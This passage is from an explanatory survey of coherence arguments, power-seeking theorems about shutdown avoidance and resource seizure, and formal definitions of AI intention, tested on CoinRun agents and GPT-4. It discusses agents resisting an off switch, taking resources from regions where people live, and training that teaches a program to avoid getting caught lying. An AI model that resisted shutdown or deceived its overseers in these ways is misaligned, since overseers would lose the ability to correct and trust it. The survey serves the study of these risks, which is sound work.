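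She illustrates the second point with two parked cars. In the first, a couple are enjoying each other's company. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. An observer could describe both couples as wanting to stay where they are. But the second couple have a reason to resolve their disagreement, and once they do, they will probably drive off.

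Her example of an AI is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week and then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes that were the point of the upgrade. If the assistant actually wants the user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one purchase to the next, its own preferences give it a reason to change. An analyst could instead suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

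Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. An agent might notice the conflict and revise its preferences, its designers or a selection process might revise them, or more coherent agents might outcompete it. She focuses on self-revision and expects the other two to work similarly.

Coherence alone wouldn't make an agent goal-directed, because Shah's twitching robot can also count as coherent. Grace therefore predicts that an agent revising its preferences would keep similar ones but waste less. For example, an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between 10 and 15 blue balls will more likely settle on a price such as 12 than develop a desire for one particular sequence of red and blue purchases. An agent that wastes less is better at getting what it wants, much as a company wastes less effort once it stops alternating between three chief executives with different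 plans.

She doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and she observes that people have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years, including on Allais's puzzle. It isn't obvious that coherence arguments apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences. An agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays than on other days isn't incoherent. But if its owner has refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the owner has a reason to change the agent.

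In the comments on Grace's post, she and Shah found that they had been discussing different steps of the argument. Grace distinguished weakly having goals (having some drive toward something at least sometimes) from strongly having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Shah agreed that coherence arguments can support the move from weak goals to strong ones, though he didn't know how large the effect would be. He had been denying that intelligence alone implies even weak goals. Grace likewise thought the pressure toward coherence probably disappears for systems with no goals at all.

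### Richard Ngo's question about real agents

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought both sides were missing something more basic. His only objection to the claim that weakly goal-directed agents have reason to become expected-utility maximizers was that he didn't know what it meant for a real agent to be one. Grace had treated the utility function as internal to the agent, but she suggested that an internal preference might be something that tends to produce actions favoring certain outcomes. Ngo argued that this again defines preferences by behavior, so Shah's objection still applies.

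Ngo compared utility to health points in video games. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about such games, for example that having more points is always better. People also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that the human body contains a quantity that works like health points. Ngo thought that utility, too, was clearly related to something real, but in a way that nobody yet understood well.

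Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that the analogy could support the opposite conclusion. If someone proved that doctors with limited resources should treat patients as though they had health points, he said, that would be a major advance, even without a precise definition of damage. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but said that an engineer trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolic pathways. Ngo thinks researchers who design AI systems on the basis of utility functions make a similar mistake, because they need to know how concepts, instincts and desires work together.

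Ngo's objection also applies to Grace's gym example, which works because she tells us what the assistant wants. Researchers studying a trained network would first have to show that it contains preferences for better memberships and more money, and that these preferences conflict.

### Training that rewards outcomes

In 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in a comment on Shah's 2018 essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He argued that Shah had missed how the coherence argument works in practice. Strategies that go in circles will score poorly in almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes. Evolution has a similar effect, which he thinks explains why animals in daily life mostly act as if they rank their desires.

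Suppose a trading program is trained in a simulated market and scored on the value of the cash and fruit it holds at the end of each day. A version that goes around the fruit loop ten times ends the day 30 cents behind a version that keeps its apple, so the updates make circling less likely. Even if we interpret the circling as a preference for histories in which the program trades in circles, that version still finishes 30 cents behind, so training would remove the preference along with the behavior it causes.

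A reply in the same discussion split the argument into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is that an agent that cares about outcomes will pursue the familiar instrumental goals if it is competent enough. The commenter took Shah to be saying only that the argument needs both claims. Training may well make the first claim true, and the commenter thought developers were already training systems this way, especially through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when an automatic check confirms its result.

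Part of the remaining disagreement was about what "coherence arguments" means. One participant thought the term covered a wide range of arguments, many of which do imply goal-directed behavior. Another wanted to reserve it for the claim that agents effective at steering toward outcomes will act like utility maximizers, and to treat the claim that developers will train such agents as a separate prediction. Separating the two claims is useful because they need different evidence. A proof can support the first, but the second is an empirical question.

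The second participant illustrated the gap with a play stock market in a classroom. The students want the prices on the screen to show their favorite numbers, such as 69, 666 and 67, and don't care how much pretend money they have at the end. The market would be full of obvious chances to profit that nobody bothered to take, and a theorem about traders who want money wouldn't predict what happened.

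The answer was that these students would soon run out of money. Suppose a share will pay $5 at the end of the game and a student buys it for $6.66 because she likes the number. She loses $1.66 on every share, and the seller gains it. Players who try to make money would then account for most of the trading, even if nobody had set out to be coherent. The student could keep influencing prices only if someone kept giving her more money.

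The defender of the classroom example replied that whether AI systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes is the question in dispute. In the market example, bankruptcy takes away the students' influence but doesn't change their taste in numbers. Training changes the network itself, so in that respect it is more powerful. But it acts only on what affects the score. If the simulated fruit market never gives the trading program a chance to prevent its own shutdown, the daily scores don't directly shape how it would respond to such a chance.

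### Agents that care partly about outcomes

Many agents could fall between the two cases that the dispute often presents, an agent that cares only about results and a robot that twitches. Consider a purchasing program that counts each dollar it saves as +1 and each lie it tells a supplier as −500. It would lie to save $600 but not to save $400. Its preferences are complete and transitive, so nobody can run a money pump on it, and it pursues savings competently. But someone who assumed it cared only about money would wrongly predict that it would lie to save $400.

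Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, gives three main reasons someone might expect AI to become ruthlessly focused on consequences, which he calls the external competition argument, the internal competition argument and the training argument. He considers all three "directionally valid".

A rival program with no aversion to lying could save an extra $400 on some deals, and customers who looked only at the price would switch to it, though those worried about lawsuits might not. Within the program that is averse to lying, the part that pursues savings might find a way around the penalty, such as hiring a broker who lies on the program's behalf. One early commenter on Shah's essay made a similar, more general prediction that if part of an agent is goal-directed, that part will tend to remove the behavior that isn't. But if the program is also averse to lies told on its behalf, hiring the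 broker incurs the same penalty as lying.

The effect of training depends on what the score measures. If it measures only savings, the program earns less reward each time it avoids a profitable lie, and updates will tend to weaken its reluctance to lie. If reviewers also subtract points for the lies they discover, training could preserve that reluctance or turn it into a reluctance to get caught. These two results would look the same in the training records if the reviewers caught every lie, but they could lead to very different behavior later.

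People are evidence that capable agents can keep mixed motives. Thornley points out that most people aren't consequentialists; many keep promises even when breaking them would bring better results. This shows only that capability and mixed motives can coexist, since people aren't trained the way AI systems are and have limited ability to rewrite their own motives.

### What is proved and what is predicted

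Mathematicians can prove more if they assume that only the final state matters. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* makes this assumption. Suppose a warehouse robot delivers a box to the red room when it could have delivered it to the blue room, and in another situation does the reverse. If both choices are optimal, each room must be worth at least as much as the other, so the two are worth the same. If contradictions of this kind connect all the final states, the robot's policy is optimal only if every final state has the same value. The theorem is that every other policy is optimal for some set of values that are not all equal.

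This result rules out a robot that contradicts itself about every room, but the standard is low. With a hundred rooms, a robot could contradict itself about 99 of them and still meet it, as long as the contradictions didn't extend to the last one. The theorem also assumes that value depends only on where the box ends up, which Yudkowsky's critics wanted him to defend separately.

The case for expecting coherent AI systems therefore rests on predictions about training. Developers would have to keep rewarding long-term results, and training would have to remove wasteful inconsistency in situations the developers never scored. The systems would also have to care mainly about the outcomes that earned reward, with other concerns too weak to change what they do when the stakes are high. The argument doesn't require perfect coherence. According to one participant in the debate over Thornley's essay,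 the standard prediction is that systems will be coherent enough that people can't rely on their inconsistencies to shut them down.

Researchers could test parts of this prediction by training the trading program on fruit until it stopped paying for trades that led back to the fruit it started with, and then offering it unfamiliar goods or a choice about its own shutdown. If its choices among the new goods were consistent, that would suggest that training had produced something more general than a habit of avoiding losses on fruit. Its response to shutdown would be a separate result, because a program can trade consistently even if it has no preference about whether it keeps running.

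## What theorems about power-seeking assume

Knowing that a system has consistent preferences isn't enough to predict what it would do about an off switch. Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with many different goals would gather resources or avoid being shut down. Critics mostly accept the mathematics but dispute the assumptions and whether trained systems satisfy them.

### Taking resources from a neglected region

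Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model of Omohundro's claim that agents with very different goals have reason to acquire resources. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in one of finitely many states. At every step the agent acts in each region, and some actions require resources while others produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of a score for each region's final state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent finds and follows the best available strategy.

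Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region and can extract resources there without a lasting loss of resources, as with solar panels that eventually generate as much energy as was used to build them. Suppose also that the extracted resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy involves taking them, because leaving the region alone would lead to a worse result elsewhere and the agent would gain no utility from the region to offset that.

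The theorem also covers an agent whose utility depends slightly on the state of the region where people live. Suppose the agent can get a utility of 10 elsewhere without that region's resources, or 14 with them. If the best and worst states of the human region differ by at most 3 in utility, every optimal strategy takes the resources, because the gain of 4 exceeds the largest possible loss. If they can differ by 5, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent does. The purchasing program that would lie to save $600 but not $400 makes the same kind of trade-off.

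In their toy example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which destroys the bit, or spend a unit to flip one. It wants 1s in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to a region, it burns all or all but one of the bits there, as long as the other regions start with enough 0s to flip. If it cares about the region, it sets bits to 1 or burns them until at most one 0 remains. Inhabitants of either kind of region who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s would probably lose it.

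Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They acknowledge that no realistic system can find the best strategy, but they expect a powerful system that approximates maximization to strip a region of resources if it can work out how. One of their two suggestions for avoiding this danger is not to build systems that maximize a utility function. Their model is more informative about resources than about shutdown, because the agent stands outside its environment and shutdown is represented only by a special rule that removes the agent's effective actions.

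### A robot with four places to stop

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorems about shutdown, which are based on counting how many reward functions make an action optimal.

A robot in a corridor can press its own off switch or enter a hall that leads to rooms A, B and C. It has four possible end states (off, A, B and C), it stays permanently in the one it reaches, and its reward depends only on that state. Since we know nothing about the robot's goal, we draw the reward for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one is a room with probability 3/4, in which case an optimal robot does not press the switch.

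Turner and colleagues don't need to assume that distribution. Take any four different numbers and assign them to the end states in all 24 possible orders. Off gets the highest number in 6 of them and a room gets it in the other 18. The proof works by swapping. If off has the highest reward, exchanging its reward with A's produces an assignment in which A has the highest, so every assignment that favors the switch has a partner that favors the hall. The general theorem takes the following as given:

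- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- Reward depends only on the state.
- The agent follows an optimal policy for its reward function.
- Every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states counts equally.

Suppose the futures available after one action include a relabeled copy of those available after another, and the agent can't reach either set by a different route. Then the action with more options is optimal for at least as many reassignments of reward among states as the other action. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favor it.

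A related result covers agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. They tend not to settle in any given state, and since shutdown is a state the agent can't leave, they tend to avoid entering it. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score. The result depends on the agent caring about the long run. If our robot cared only about the next moment, it would compare being off with being in the hall, and random rewards would favor each equally often.

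Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions and excluding the reward for the starting state. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose either of two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards. This definition doesn't guarantee that optimal agents seek power. They describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because going through the more powerful state is usually a detour.

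### What the rewards are attached to

The figure of 3/4 depends on giving shutdown a single reward. Suppose the robot's utility instead depends on its sequence of actions, the kind of history that Shah's construction uses. After pressing the switch, the robot can still send one of three signals to its motors (left, right or stop), though the motors no longer respond. Three sequences then begin with the switch and three with the hall. If we draw a utility for each of the six independently, the sequence with the highest utility begins with the hall with probability 1/2.

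We have only allowed the robot to care about which useless signal it sends after it is switched off, and the building and the robot's abilities are the same as before. Almost nobody expects a real system to care about that, but the theorem doesn't exclude it without the assumption that reward depends only on the state.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gets a similar reversal without using histories. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has five states and our robot's hall still leads to three rooms, five of the eight possible end states are in Dreamland, so the best one is there with probability 5/8. By the same reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents would now enter Dreamland.

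If we accept that prediction, engineers can easily fix the danger. If we reject it because a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much alike, then counting states no longer supports the original prediction either. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer. A defender could reply that rooms differ in ways that agents often care about, whereas dreams about sheep don't. That is plausible, but it means we have to know which differences matter to the agent before we count, which is the problem Broome faced with Maurice's holidays.

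Another option is to count only goals with short descriptions. The GreaterWrong article *Instrumental convergence* does this informally, calling a strategy convergent if it includes the best policies for most "compactly describable" goals. Goals that assign arbitrary values to useless motor signals would need long descriptions, so they would count for little. But the theorem of Turner and colleagues treats every reassignment of rewards equally, so it doesn't directly apply to this narrower set. Someone would have to show that goals with short descriptions also favor the hall, or that training favors goals that do.

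### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any retargetable decision procedure, which is roughly one that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing its parameters, such as the rewards it receives. A robot that accepts any end state with a reward above some cutoff is retargetable, and so is one that seeks the end state with the lowest reward. If we draw rewards as before and the procedure treats all four end states alike apart from their rewards, either robot ends up in a room with probability 3/4. A robot that presses the off switch whatever the rewards are isn't retargetable.

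This result covers many more systems, including ones that make mistakes or can't see the whole environment. It still counts every permutation of the parameters equally. Its broader scope means it implies less about motives. A robot that picks one of the four end states at random also ends up in a room three times out of four, but only because three of the four end states are rooms, not because it is trying to stay on.

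Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) adds the effect of training, which rules out some reward functions. Krakovna and Kramár define the training-compatible goals as those consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They show that an agent that has learned one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces a new choice between shutting down and staying on. They still assume that the trained agent has such a goal and pursues it competently in the new situation.

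The probability can depend heavily on which end states the robot encountered in training. If our robot was trained in a different building and never encountered any of the four, we can't infer from its training how it values them, and the probability that it prefers a room stays at 3/4. Now suppose that training included the off switch and fixed its value at 0.9, while the three rooms are new and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The robot then prefers a room only if at least one is worth more than 0.9, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

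Thorstad makes a more general objection to counting permutations. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations in which he prefers a crime, without making him more likely to commit one. The same may be true of an AI system that learns values from reasonably good training data. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others because designers try to choose good reward functions. But they add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

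"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" says that it doesn't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Turner later became more critical of how people used his results. In comments after the retargetability paper, he complained that researchers kept discussing optimal policies because they knew how to formalize them, even though trained policies were what mattered. He thought his own theorems had contributed to this. He also didn't think Krakovna and Kramár's paper had made progress on the incentives of trained policies. By then he was working on shard theory, which describes trained networks in terms of many context-dependent influences.

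Turner's criticism is strongest against treating the theorems as forecasts. Krakovna and Kramár address the right question, generalization from training to new situations. But they assume an agent that has learned a reward function, and much of the dispute is about whether training produces such an agent.

### Random desires and three kinds of choice

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He grants this assumption for the sake of argument, though he thinks it reasonable to doubt that a system trained for a task would have random desires. His agent assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, and each of these includes the action the agent takes. He notes that Turner et al. and Benson-Tilsen and Soares instead assume what he calls "small world" decisions, in which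 the description of an outcome leaves out some of this information.

In any single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer action A to action B as the reverse. But when there are three or more actions, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. An action with one certain result has the value of that result, while the value of an action with many possible results is an average over them. Averages tend to fall nearer the middle, so the uncertain action is less often the best or the worst. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. When three actions are available, each has at least a 25 percent chance of being chosen, however the decision is set up.

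This gives Sia a bias toward actions that leave less to chance. Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping her present desires and, when decisions come in sequence, toward actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. Staying alive might even leave more to chance than shutting down, if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent. These results fit our robot example, where having more rooms to choose from favors the hall, but not if the robot has just as many distinct things to do after shutdown.

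Gallow also argues that having a use for something doesn't make it rational to pursue it. Becoming a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent that only wants to calculate digits of π may not want to stop to turn people's atoms into something else. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, however, utility depends only on the final state of each region, so an interruption doesn't lower the agent's utility unless it leaves a region in a worse final state.

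Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, contest the bias toward keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, even a perfectly rational agent might let its final goal change, contrary to Bostrom's expectation.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but that it may not help us predict much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. If one option offers a laboratory and another offers a loyal staff, which gives more power may depend on what the agent wants to do.

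### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, asks whether the theorems support the conclusion people usually draw from them, that AI agents would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks that conclusion needs a much stronger premise than that power is useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Proponents of the argument therefore have to show that AI agents would want power so much, and care so little about the harm to others, that they would be willing to disempower humanity.

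The theorem about the off switch doesn't show that power-seeking agents would disempower others, because a robot might resist being switched off and do nothing else to anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. An agent could seek power, in their technical sense, to benefit people.

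Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to countries, which may seek power without destroying every rival, partly because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem implies that modest concern protects people only when the agent would lose more by harming them than it would gain, and a more capable agent may be able to gain more. An agent that absolutely refused to harm people would be safer, but its preferences would violate the continuity axiom if no gain, however large, could outweigh even the smallest chance of harm.

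Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would be as morally ignorant as the agents in these models. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked if it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can recognize an outrageous plan, but weaker evidence about what a system would do with real tools and a strong incentive. Thorstad himself distinguishes understanding a moral reason from being motivated by it in his 2024 paper.

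### Conditions that engineers can check

A theorem with demanding assumptions can still be useful if someone can check whether a system meets them. Suppose a company writes a warehouse planner that scores the final positions of boxes, searches every possible plan and carries out the best one. Its engineers can see in the code that the reward function gives no value to obeying an off switch. If being switched off would leave boxes in the wrong places, plans that avoid it will score higher. Once the reward function is written, the engineers can work out the best plan directly, without counting permutations. The counting argument is useful before they choose a reward function, because it shows that one chosen without any thought for shutdown could easily favor staying on.

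Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem compares how much an agent could gain from a region's resources with how much it cares about the region. This is useful at the design stage because engineers know which two quantities to estimate. Thorstad complains that power-seeking theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, but designers could use at least this theorem to choose a utility function under which taking the resources is never worthwhile, provided they can build a system that maximizes it.

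Researchers can't read a reward function from a trained network, so they would have to test the assumptions by experiment. They could test retargetability by training copies of a network with different rewards and seeing whether the behavior changes to match. They could then test Krakovna and Kramár's prediction by leaving every choice about shutdown out of training and offering one afterwards. If many separately trained networks avoided shutdown only when it interfered with the rewarded result, that would be evidence that they had learned goals about outcomes. If they avoided it equally often when it made no difference to that result, a habit of choosing actions that keep an episode going would explain their behavior just as well.

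## Formal definitions of intention and deception

A robot might avoid its off switch out of habit, or because being switched off would stop it from delivering its boxes. Calling the avoidance intentional makes a claim about the robot's reasons. Several researchers have tried to define intention precisely enough to check such claims, and others have based definitions of deception on theirs. The best-developed definitions compare what an agent did with what it would have done if some outcome had not depended on its choice.

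### What the agent would have done otherwise

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) discusses a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Someone pulls a lever that sends it down a side track, where it kills one person. She caused that death but didn't intend it, because she would have pulled the lever even if the person on the side track had survived. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have acted differently had the action not affected that outcome.

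Applying this definition requires knowing what the agent would have done in a situation that never happened. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner work this out by assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. They give it a probability distribution over the ways the world might be and a utility function over complete outcomes, then calculate what it would have chosen. The analyst supplies the utility function, and the definition includes no method for finding it.

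In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. To Louis, Rufus's death is worth 100, Sibella's is worth 0, and going to jail is worth −200. Suppose the bomb is certain to kill both and brings a 10 percent chance of jail. Planting it then has an expected utility of 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, so Louis would not plant the bomb. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0, so he would still plant it. Louis therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

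Now suppose each death is worth 50 to Louis. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 50 and planting the bomb would still be worth 80. The same is true of Sibella, so the rough definition implies that Louis intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his reason to act if all of them were guaranteed together. If both deaths were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 100, which is more than 80, so he intends both.

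Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the alternatives we compare the action with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have taken one that pays the same and pleases his parents. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, since he would have earned the money either way. The choice of variables matters too. In one version of the trolley problem, a person diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it stops because it hits a man. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, she intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

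What an agent intends depends most on the utility function we assign to it. The function from Shah's construction rewards only what the agent actually does, so guaranteeing a consequence never makes another action as good, and the agent intends none of the consequences of its actions. An agent that behaves identically but has a utility function about money or deaths may intend several.

### Ward and colleagues' definition

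*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to trained systems. In the plain version of its definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if a different action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to collect the money. He would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows the fire will destroy it.

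The definition also covers means to an end. If a robot gets the beans, runs the espresso machine and resists being switched off because fetching the coffee depends on these things, it does them intentionally. The definition can be used to classify the robot's resistance if it occurs, but doesn't predict that a robot trained to fetch coffee will resist.

The plain version can fail when an agent acts for several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth $40 to her and the donation costs $50, so donating leaves her $70 better off. If one benefit were guaranteed whether or not she donated, keeping her money would be worth only $40, and she would still donate. If two were guaranteed, keeping it would be worth $80, and she wouldn't. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if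 it belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the reason to act. Each benefit belongs to such a pair. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend that outcome under this definition, because removing it from any set makes no difference to whether she would donate.

The final definition also accounts for chance. Suppose a spy sends signals that lead enemy submarines into a minefield, which is sometimes to the east and sometimes to the west. Sometimes a signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to choose the mined direction anyway. The spy wanted that result but didn't intentionally cause it, since it would have happened whatever he sent. The definition therefore specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome, and again requires the smallest set of them.

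Ward and colleagues state all this in a structural causal influence model. This is a causal graph with three types of variable: chance events, decisions and utilities. Arrows show which variables affect which others, and an equation for each variable other than the decisions says how. Suppose the agent follows policy π and could have followed policy π′. Take some outcomes Y and some circumstances W, and fix Y in those circumstances at the values it would have had under π. The agent intends these outcomes if

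expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed in W,

and if no smaller choice of Y or W satisfies the inequality. The graph represents the agent's own beliefs about the world, so an agent can't intend an outcome that it believes it can't affect.

### The recommender and the immune user

Their running example is a program that recommends videos. Half of its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the program knows each user's preference. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Users watch anything that matches their preference or is addictive. The program's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

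Matching each user's preference and showing everyone addictive content both always earn 1. Suppose the program shows everyone addictive content. The alternative of always showing comedy earns 1 half the time, so its expected utility is 0.5. If drama lovers were guaranteed to watch as well, always showing comedy would earn 1, making it just as good as showing addictive content. The program therefore intends drama lovers to watch. A comparison with always showing drama shows that it also intends comedy lovers to watch.

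If we compare showing addictive content with matching each user's preference, however, the program does not intend to get people to watch, because matching earns 1 even if we guarantee nothing. The aim of getting people to watch explains why the program prefers addictive content to a single genre, but not why it prefers addictive content to what people like.

The example also shows why Ward and colleagues changed the earlier definition. Suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, which gives the program an especially high utility, and the program can't influence when this happens. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent can intend to bring about an outcome only if it is the best one the agent considers possible. The program would then intend people to watch only when they are asleep, the one case it can't affect. Under the newer definition, it intends people to watch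 only in cases where its choice affects whether they watch.

Now suppose the program's utility is 1 whenever it shows addictive content, whether or not anyone watches. It still shows everyone addictive content, but it no longer intends that they watch. Guaranteeing an audience for a comedy wouldn't make showing one any better for the program, because its utility would be 0 with or without an audience. Ward and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph contains a path from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. Here the path goes directly from the decision to the utility, without passing through whether people watch.

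A company that looked only at its viewing records couldn't tell these two programs apart. It could if it found or simulated a user who is immune to addictive content and watches only what matches their preference.

| User and content shown | Utility if watching counts | Utility if showing addictive content counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user, addictive content | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary user, preferred genre | 1 | 0 |
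| Immune user, addictive content | 0 | 1 |
| Immune user, preferred genre | 1 | 0 |

If the user is immune, the program that maximizes watching switches to the user's preferred genre, and the other program behaves as before. The two utility functions fit the old behavior equally well but predict different responses to the new user.

The test assumes that the program can detect that the user is immune. If it keeps showing addictive content, it may not be aiming for watch time, or it may not have detected that this user isn't watching. The company could retrain the program on immune users, but a change in behavior would then show what the training rewards, which isn't necessarily what the original network was pursuing. Switching to the preferred genre isn't conclusive either, because a program with a simple rule to show that genre after three skipped videos would also switch, although it might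 not represent watch time at all.

### Inferring intention from behavior

Researchers usually can't read a trained network's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral definition that refers to neither. We observe the system's policy, fix some outcome at the value that policy would have produced, and check whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of outcomes and circumstances would have led to a change, the system behaviorally intended the outcome.

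They prove that this definition agrees with the subjective one under two conditions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning that it maximizes expected utility however we intervene on its environment. It must also depart from the alternative policy only when doing so yields strictly more utility.

To prove the equivalence, first suppose the system switches from π to π′ when we fix an outcome at the value π would have produced. Fixing the outcome at that value doesn't change how well π does. Since the system is optimal, π′ must now be at least as good as π, which is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, suppose π′ would be at least as good as π with the outcome fixed. An optimal system switches to π′ if it is better, and the second condition makes the system switch if the two are equally good.

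Ties are common in these tests. If we guarantee that a user will watch whatever appears, every choice gives the watch-time program a utility of 1, so an optimal program could keep showing addictive content. Without the second condition, we would wrongly conclude that the program never intended anyone to watch. The immune user is a better test of this program because continuing as before would lower its utility.

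The theorem removes the need to know which utility function the system maximizes, but it still assumes that the system maximizes one. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, under the behavioral definition, any system that adapts when its environment changes may count as having intent. They consider the definition more appropriate the better a utility-maximizing model fits the system, a position close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance".

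### Tests on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioral definition to experiments that other researchers had run with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to collect a coin. An agent trained on the standard version, where the coin is always at the right end, learned to run there, and it kept running when the researchers placed a coin directly in front of it. Since guaranteeing the coin didn't change its policy, the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for running to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when a coin was directly in front of it, so by the behavioral definition it had intended to get the coin.

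A complete test would check every smaller combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible. The result is still informative because both agents collected the coin in the standard game, and an observer who assumed that both were pursuing it would have been wrong about one of them.

Ward and colleagues also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew an aspirin if he wasn't allergic. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him medical help.

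In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed. If the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting at the yellow fruit. The apple serves as a control, showing that GPT-4 didn't drop the hints whenever the user named a fruit. Another version of the prompt said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". In its written reasoning, GPT-4 planned to get the user to say "monkey" first, and it moved on to "banana" once the user had done so.

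These tests treat any response with a different meaning as a change of policy, although a single policy can produce different answers to different prompts. If a different response were enough to show intention, the float valve in a toilet tank would intend to fill the tank, because it stays closed when someone has already filled the tank with a bucket. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far the distinction between an agent and its policy applies to language models.

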